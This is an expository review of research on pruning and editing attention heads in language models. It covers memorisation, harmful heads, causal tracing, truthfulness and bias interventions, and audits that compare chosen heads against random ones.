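Language models can reproduce passages from their training data word for word, which raises privacy and copyright problems. The preprint *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, 2026) tests whether removing spare heads reduces this memorisation. It counts a sequence as memorised if a model given the first $k$ tokens generates exactly the next $k$.

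They froze each model and trained an on-off gate for every head by minimising

$$\max(0,\ L_{\text{gated}} - L_{\text{orig}}) + \lambda \sum_h \text{sigmoid}(\alpha_h)$$

where $L_{\text{orig}}$ is the unpruned model's loss and $\alpha_h$ sets the gate, which is on when the sigmoid exceeds 0.5. The first term penalises any increase in the loss, and the second favours closing gates. The loss comes from either WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, or LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Nothing in the objective refers to memorised text.

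For GPT-2-XL, which has 1,200 heads, the results at $k = 32$ were as follows. Random results are averages of five draws.

| Gates trained on | Heads removed | Sequences reproduced | Perplexity on that benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5,540 | 10.08 (WikiText), 25.97 (LAMBADA) |
| WikiText | 729 | 473 | 9.16 |
| Random heads | 729 | 330 | 146.82 |
| LAMBADA | 558 | 1,133 | 25.09 |
| Random heads | 558 | 330 | 91.38 |

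Pruning with the WikiText gates removed 61% of the heads, eliminated 91.5% of the reproductions, and improved perplexity. Removing random heads left fewer reproductions, but it also raised perplexity to 147, and a model that damaged will rarely reproduce 32 tokens of any text.

The gates predict very well which heads can be removed without lowering the benchmark score, but there is little evidence that they identify the heads responsible for memorisation. In two Pythia models, using the gates to remove heads left fewer reproductions of memorised text than random removal in 10 of 12 comparisons, though often by a small margin (7,222 against 7,503 in one case). The number of heads removed seems to matter more. In all three models, the WikiText gates removed more heads than the LAMBADA gates and left fewer reproductions. *Pruning as a Defense* (2025) also found that memorisation fell further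 as more of a model was pruned, even though the pruning did not target the parts responsible.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro report the same three counts for removing 729 random heads from GPT-2-XL as for removing 558: 140, 330 and 910 for $k$ of 16, 32 and 50. Separate experiments with five random draws each would almost never agree on all three numbers. They may have copied the counts from one table to the other by mistake, in which case at least one comparison with random heads is wrong.

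The measure also makes large reductions easy. The test set for each model contains only sequences that the unpruned model reproduces perfectly, so any change to the model can only lower the count, and a single wrong token breaks a match. If pruning changed 5% of tokens, independently of each other, only 19% of the 32-token sequences would still match. A fairer test would include text that is equally predictable but not memorised, which Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro leave for future work.

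They do have some evidence of a more specific effect. In GPT-2-XL, the gap between the logits of the two most likely tokens roughly halved on memorised text, from 7.68 to 3.86, but fell only from 2.02 to 1.76 on other text.

Side effects remain mostly unmeasured. Each pruned model was tested only on separate examples from the benchmark used to set its gates. The WikiText results may have improved partly because the gates adapted the model to Wikipedia articles, and a model without 61% of its heads could have lost many abilities that it doesn't need to predict such articles. An easy first check would have been to test the WikiText-pruned models on LAMBADA and the LAMBADA-pruned models on WikiText.

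### Heads whose removal improves answers

Some heads lower accuracy on certain questions. In *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025) zeroed one head at a time in four models and tested each version on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. Removing some heads lowered accuracy sharply, but removing others raised it. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, removing one head in layer 15 raised accuracy on counting and probability problems by 16 points.

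That 16-point gain is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the category has only 38 questions, so the gain amounts to six more correct answers, and Nguyen and colleagues picked the best of many heads using the same questions on which they reported the gain. In layer 21 of the same model, removing head 9 raised accuracy on counting and probability from 63% to 82% but lowered it on precalculus from 66% to 59%. Some of these changes are probably due to chance.

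SPRINT chooses which heads to remove for each question. In training, it learns a vector for each head and a way to turn questions into vectors, so that each question is close to the heads whose removal led to a correct answer. For a new question, SPRINT finds the $N$ nearest heads, and the model answers $N$ times with a different one of these heads removed each time. The experiments tested this on new questions, using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with heads from five layers and the datasets MATH500 and GSM8K, a school maths set.

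SPRINT beat ordinary sampling from the unpruned model for nearly all values of $N$ on both datasets. It also beat drawing heads at random from those that had worked best in training, which suggests that matching heads to questions helps. The improvements were largest for $N$ between 1 and 4, but Nguyen and colleagues show them only in a graph.

Much of SPRINT's value for larger $N$ comes from having several attempts. A question counts as solved if any of the $N$ answers is correct, and an oracle that knows the solution picks the answer. If two pruned versions each solve 70% of questions and their mistakes are independent, together they score 91%, even though neither is better than an unpruned model that also solves 70%. In practice, a user would need another way to recognise the correct answer. Only the result for $N = 1$ measures how much removing the chosen head improves a single answer.

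In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) show that removing heads can help without repeated attempts. For each task, they used one set of questions to choose up to three heads, then removed them for every question in a separate test set. Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of three models and four tasks. The largest gain was 13.1 points, on arithmetic in SmolLM3, but half the gains were 2.14 points or less. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) similarly found that removing single heads could correct errors in multi-step reasoning while keeping correct predictions.

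A harmful head usually does not have a low pruning score, so these results are not good evidence for editing unimportant heads. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter analyse a small attention model that learns two tasks. Task A requires ignoring a certain input, and task B requires multiplying it by $a$. When trained equally on both, the model compromises by multiplying the input by $a/2$, which gives a squared error of $a^2/4$ on each task. They prove that training can concentrate this conflict in particular heads, whose removal helps one task and harms the other.

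In the simplest case, one head produces the whole compromise. Removing it lowers the error on A to 0 and raises the error on B to $a^2$. With a mask $\xi$ on that head, the two errors are $(\xi a/2)^2$ and $(a - \xi a/2)^2$, and their slopes at $\xi = 1$ are $a^2/2$ and $-a^2/2$. The slopes average to zero, but the mask-gradient score averages their absolute values, which gives $a^2/2$. The head would therefore rank as important, and someone who edited only the lowest-ranked heads would miss it. The sign of the slope on task A alone would identify it as a head to remove for that task.

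## Audits that test chosen heads against random heads

A selection rule is useful only if edits at the heads it picks work better than edits elsewhere. Three audits have checked this for particular scores, but none tested a plain pruning score such as the mask gradient or an L0 gate. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested causal tracing in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, but on feed-forward layers instead of heads. Wang and Veitch tested the probe accuracies that ITI uses. Alam tested a score that compares what each head contributes to fair and unfair answers.

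### Causal tracing and weight edits

Researchers use causal tracing to find the layers that carry a fact, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt that asks for the fact and store its activations.
2. Add random noise to the token vectors of the university's name and run the model again, so that it no longer answers "Spain".
3. In the noisy run, restore the stored outputs of a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the probability of "Spain" comes back.

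Hase and colleagues did this for 652 facts in GPT-J, restoring five feed-forward layers at a time. They then edited each fact with ROME, a method that changes one feed-forward weight matrix so that the model gives a new answer, such as "Sweden". They repeated the edit at nine layers.

Tracing results were a poor guide to where to edit, because edits at a given layer generally worked no better for facts traced to that layer. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

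That comparison is a bit unfair to tracing, because ROME succeeded almost completely at every layer except the last, which left little for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and some of these left much more to explain. For example, when they fine-tuned one layer to strengthen a true fact, the layer explained 38.3% of the variance and tracing added only one percentage point. Across the 20 combinations, tracing added at most 3.2 points, on a task they had designed to resemble tracing, in which the edited model had to give the right answer despite noise in the name.

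Their explanation is that many layers could store a given fact, and some of them happen to store it. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit at one layer can override what several others contribute.

### What carries over to heads

One of their extra checks is close to pruning. Instead of tracing, they zeroed the feed-forward outputs at the name's tokens in five layers and measured how much the right answer's probability fell. This is like setting a mask to 0 and computing the loss on a single fact. The size of the drop didn't predict where ROME worked either, so the layers a real model needs most for a fact can differ from the layers where editing works best, even when need is measured by removal.

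The percentages don't apply to attention heads. A feed-forward layer can write any vector to the residual stream, while a head in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model can write only within a 128-dimensional subspace of the stream's 4,096 dimensions, so a head should be less able to override everything else. The audit also measured which facts are easiest to edit at a given layer, whereas someone choosing heads needs to know which heads are best for one behaviour. Location clearly mattered for these edits, since the layer usually explained most of the variance, but tracing didn't help choose the layer for a particular fact.

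### Fixed and optimised edits at ITI's heads

Wang and Veitch compared the 16 heads in Alpaca with the most accurate truthfulness probes against 16 random sets of 16 heads. When they applied ITI's own offsets, the chosen heads scored much higher on the product of truthfulness and informativeness ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$). Many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

However, ITI computes its offsets from the same activations it uses to train its probes. If a probe can't tell true answers from false ones, the head's average outputs on the two are probably similar, and the offset between them is mostly noise. A random head may therefore do badly because its offset is poor, even if a better offset would work well there.

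To remove this handicap, Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Their training objective raises the probability of a true answer relative to a false one until the ratio reaches a target. As a benchmark, they trained a similar edit that could use every head, and its answers were almost always truthful and informative. The 16 chosen heads nearly matched this benchmark, but the same random sets that had done poorly with ITI's offsets often did just as well. The chosen heads kept only a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions.

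Wang and Veitch then trained edits at 24 random heads, one head at a time. The edits at five of these heads matched the benchmark, and none of the five heads had an accurate probe.

This result helps explain why the random sets did so well. If 5 in 24 heads are good enough on their own, the chance that a random set of 16 contains at least one of them is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{19}{24}\right)^{16} \approx 0.98$$

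The true share could be quite different, since 24 heads is a small sample. But 19 of the 24 heads fell short, so selection could still matter for someone who edits a single head. Wang and Veitch did not report the same test for the heads with the best probes, so it is unclear whether ITI's rule would help choose that head.

### How optimising an edit hides differences

Suppose an offset of length 1 raises some measure of truthfulness by 0.5 at one head and by 0.1 at another. If both heads get an offset of that length, the first looks five times as good. If training instead continues until the measure has risen by 0.5 at each head, the offsets reach lengths of 1 and 5, and the final answers score the same. The heads still differ in how large an edit they need, and perhaps in its side effects.

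Wang and Veitch's objective works much like this, because it penalises both overshooting the target and falling short. They also found that edits at fewer heads benefited from higher learning rates: 0.0001 for all heads, 0.0005 for 16 and 0.002 for one. This fits the idea that a larger edit can compensate for a weak site.

The strength of their edit also depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, not just the chosen ones. A "single-head" edit can therefore use information from the best heads in the layer even when it writes to the residual stream through a random head. LoFiT's offsets are constant, so they can't use this information, which may be one reason why LoFiT still scored a few points higher with chosen heads than with random ones.

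### Edit success as evidence of location

If pushing the residual stream in a certain direction makes the answers more truthful, any head that can write in that direction can have this effect, even if it normally has nothing to do with truthfulness. A successful edit shows that editing the head can change the behaviour. To show that the behaviour is located in that head, researchers would also need evidence that the head is necessary for it, or at least that the same edit fails at most other heads.

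Wang and Veitch conclude that successful edits provide "little to no evidence" that the edited locations encode the behaviour. This seems right for optimised edits. A fixed edit that works at the chosen heads and fails elsewhere is somewhat better evidence, but only if the offsets are equally good at both sets of heads, which was probably not true of ITI.

Where truthfulness is located in a model matters a lot for monitoring, but not if the goal is only to steer the model. Changes at unrelated heads can alter how truthful the model is, so watching a few chosen heads is not a reliable way to detect such changes.

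### Zeroing heads linked to unfair answers

Alam audited DiffHeads, a method for reducing social bias, on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The prompts set up a role-play and ask questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. An answer counts as unfair if it picks a group and as fair if it declines or hedges. The score of a head on one answer is

$$S_h = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} \max\left(0,\ (W_O^h z_{h,r}) \cdot \bar{v}\right)^2$$

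where $R$ is the set of tokens in the answer and $\bar{v}$ is a direction computed from its first eight tokens. Alam averaged the scores over unfair and fair answers separately, then selected the heads in the top 20 for unfair answers that were not also in the top 20 for fair ones. This gave ten heads in each model. The score involves no loss and no removal, so it doesn't directly measure how much the model needs a head.

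The original description of DiffHeads does not specify whether $\bar{v}$ comes from the model's final layer or from the head's own layer. Alam tried both, and the resulting lists had only 2 of 10 heads in common. The table shows the share of unfair answers to 80 new questions, excluding answers that were neither fair nor unfair.

| Model and source of $\bar{v}$ | No heads zeroed | Chosen heads zeroed | Answers left out |
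|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, final layer | 0.762 | 0.775 | 0 |
| Qwen, own layer | 0.762 | 0.873 | 1 |
| Llama, own layer | 0.708 | 0.795 | 7 |
| Llama, final layer | 0.708 | 0.582 | 25 |

Only one chosen set appeared to lower the unfairness rate, and Alam excluded that result because the model gave unusable answers to almost a third of the questions. The experiment could detect an effect, because zeroing heads that scored high on the opposite label, fair answers, made both models refuse less often.

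Alam also zeroed ten layer-matched random sets of heads in each model and excluded the sets that broke the model. Among the remaining sets, the unfairness rate ranged from 0.641 to 1.000 in Qwen and from 0.603 to 0.886 in Llama. Two of Qwen's random sets made the model significantly fairer, which no chosen set did.

Changing the prompt had a much larger effect than zeroing the chosen heads. In a separate test on Qwen, removing the role-play instructions cut the unfairness rate from 0.967 to 0.180.

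Alam used only 60 questions to select heads, compared with 2,516 in the original work, and had to guess some of the settings. The audit is therefore evidence against this score as Alam implemented it. It doesn't test the bias scores in *Bias A-head?* or ROBIN.

### Response length as an explanation

If the score doesn't identify heads that cause unfair answers, it might measure another difference between the two kinds of answer. Length was an obvious candidate, since naming a group takes fewer words than declining to choose.

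Alam checked this by rescoring the heads on the same answers, contrasting long answers with short ones and ignoring fairness. The fairness scores and the length scores correlated at −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama. Four more checks supported the length explanation. But all this evidence was correlational, and in these data short answers were usually the unfair ones.

To separate length from fairness, Alam asked the same 60 questions with two new instructions, one to explain in detail and the other to answer in a single short sentence. This produced long unfair answers and short fair ones. The table shows how the score of the ten chosen heads correlated with length and with fairness under each prompt.

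| Prompt | Length | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | −0.679 | 0.780 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.224 | 0.615 |
| Detailed explanation | −0.277 | 0.387 |
| One short sentence | −0.025 | 0.725 |

A score that measured length should correlate strongly and negatively with length under every prompt, but this score did so under only one. The short-sentence answers averaged ten tokens and varied little in length, yet the score still separated the fair ones from the unfair ones.

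When Alam pooled all four prompts, the score had a correlation of −0.758 with answer length, which would have seemed to confirm the wrong explanation. The correlation arose because the prompts differed in both answer length and average score. The choice of prompt explained 64% of the variance in the score, compared with 43% for length.

Even with length ruled out, the score may reflect words like "men" and "women" rather than bias, because nearly all the unfair short-sentence answers named a group and almost none of the fair ones did. Alam suggests comparing the probabilities of fixed answers or keeping the prompt the same for fair and unfair answers. Methods that compare matched sentences avoid the length problem, but a score from sentences that differ only in "he" and "she" could still reflect the word itself.

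### Broken answers that count as fair

Damaged models in the audit sometimes produced text such as "People from the the north", which an automatic labeller can misclassify as a refusal to choose. Depending on how researchers count such answers, the results can show an improvement that did not occur.

In an earlier test of 100 questions, the unedited Qwen model gave 98 unfair answers. After Alam zeroed one random set of heads, it gave 80 unfair answers, 2 fair ones and 18 that fitted neither category. Leaving out those 18 gives an unfairness rate of 80 out of 82, or 97.6%, which is almost the same as before. Counting them as "not unfair" lowers the rate to 80% and makes the edit look like a large improvement. Alam made this error in an early version of the analysis before noticing it.

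Leaving out unusable answers may make the remaining ones unrepresentative. Llama's apparent drop to 0.582 occurred even with unusable answers left out. Alam therefore also excluded any set of heads that made more than 20% of answers unusable.

### Why one random draw is not enough

A chosen set that is no better than random will still beat a single random set half the time. Asking more questions doesn't fix this, because it only makes the result for that set more precise. In Alam's experiment, the chosen Qwen heads had a rate of 0.775, so they would seem to reduce bias when compared with a random set at 1.000, but seem harmful when compared with one at 0.641.

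*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* found a similar spread in scores for steering where heads attend in an image. The score is the probability of the correct answer when the heads attend to the correct region, minus its probability when they attend to a wrong one. Layer-matched random sets of 100 heads scored from −0.34 to 0.84. Scores for sets from exactly the same layers could differ by more than 1, and the amount of attention their heads normally paid to images didn't explain the difference.

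It is hard to predict whether random sets will vary this much. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), a study of how to find groups of heads that work together, repeated its random-head control with eight more draws per model. In OLMo 1B the results had a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, so the original draw was representative, but in Pythia 1B the result depended mostly on which heads were drawn.

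Using more heads doesn't reliably reduce the spread either. In *Inherited Heads*, going from 29 to 71 heads narrowed the range of five draws from 0.642 to 0.258 in one audio model, but going from 34 to 66 widened it from 0.025 to 0.158 in another. Any draw gives the right answer if the chosen heads lead by ten times the spread, but if the lead is only about as large as the spread, the result can depend on which heads were drawn.

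### Why selection beats random heads in some experiments

Other experiments found a clear advantage for chosen heads. *COMPASS* (2026), which steers models towards correct reasoning, adds a fixed direction at eight heads in the last layers. Steering eight random heads from the same layers scored 41.1%, within a third of a percentage point of the unsteered model. *Inherited Heads* redirects attention to make audio models describe a requested speaker. Sets of 66 to 74 chosen heads did this in 77.5% to 97.5% of trials, better than all five layer-matched random sets in each of three models.

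*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* reports a set of heads that the model's answers clearly depended on but that worked no better than random heads for steering. Stopping two chosen sets, including this one, from attending to the image lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.12 more on relevant images than on unrelated ones. The average for random sets was close to zero, and none of the 250 tested had as large an effect. When the researchers steered the set, it scored 0.148, compared with an average of 0.147 for random sets.

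| Target | Edit | Heads | Random sets | Chosen heads better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers | fixed offsets | 16 | 16, from the whole model | yes |
| Truthful answers | optimised offsets | 16 | the same 16 | no |
| Fair answers | zeroing | 10 | 10 per model, layer-matched | no |
| Use of an image | blocking attention | 100 | 250, layer-matched | yes |
| Choice of image region | redirecting attention | 100 | 20, layer-matched | no |
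| Choice of speaker | redirecting attention | 66–74 | 5, layer-matched | yes |

Whether the edit is fixed or optimised is the best-supported explanation for the differences, because Wang and Veitch changed the edit while keeping the heads and the random sets the same. But it can't be the whole explanation, since chosen heads also failed to beat random ones in two experiments with fixed edits. One of these changed attention so strongly that the image heads attended to almost nothing but the target region. A pilot suggested that several chosen sets might beat random ones with weaker steering. However, *Inherited Heads* used an equally strong change and its chosen heads easily beat random ones, so excessive strength alone doesn't explain the failure either.

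The number of heads edited doesn't distinguish the experiments where chosen heads beat random ones from those where they didn't, although it matters within an experiment. In one audio model, editing the top 25 heads redirected the description in 28.3% of trials, the top 50 in 69.2% and the top 100 in 98.3%. Random subsets of about two thirds of those 100 heads did nearly as well as all 100. Including enough heads from the right group therefore seems much more important than ranking them exactly within it.

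The result could also depend on which behaviour is being edited. Copying a word or following one speaker requires the model to move particular information between positions, which is what attention heads do. It is less obvious that a few heads should control whether an answer is fair. But Alam's negative result could equally mean that the score picked the wrong heads, and the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

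Weak controls probably explain some of the positive results. Wang and Veitch, for example, drew their random heads from the whole model, so part of the advantage of ITI's heads could come from being in better layers. But Huang's copying heads beat 1,000 layer-matched draws on data not used to choose them, and the image heads that the model needed beat 250. Both results come from disabling heads or blocking their attention, whereas none of the steering experiments in the table used more than 20 random sets.
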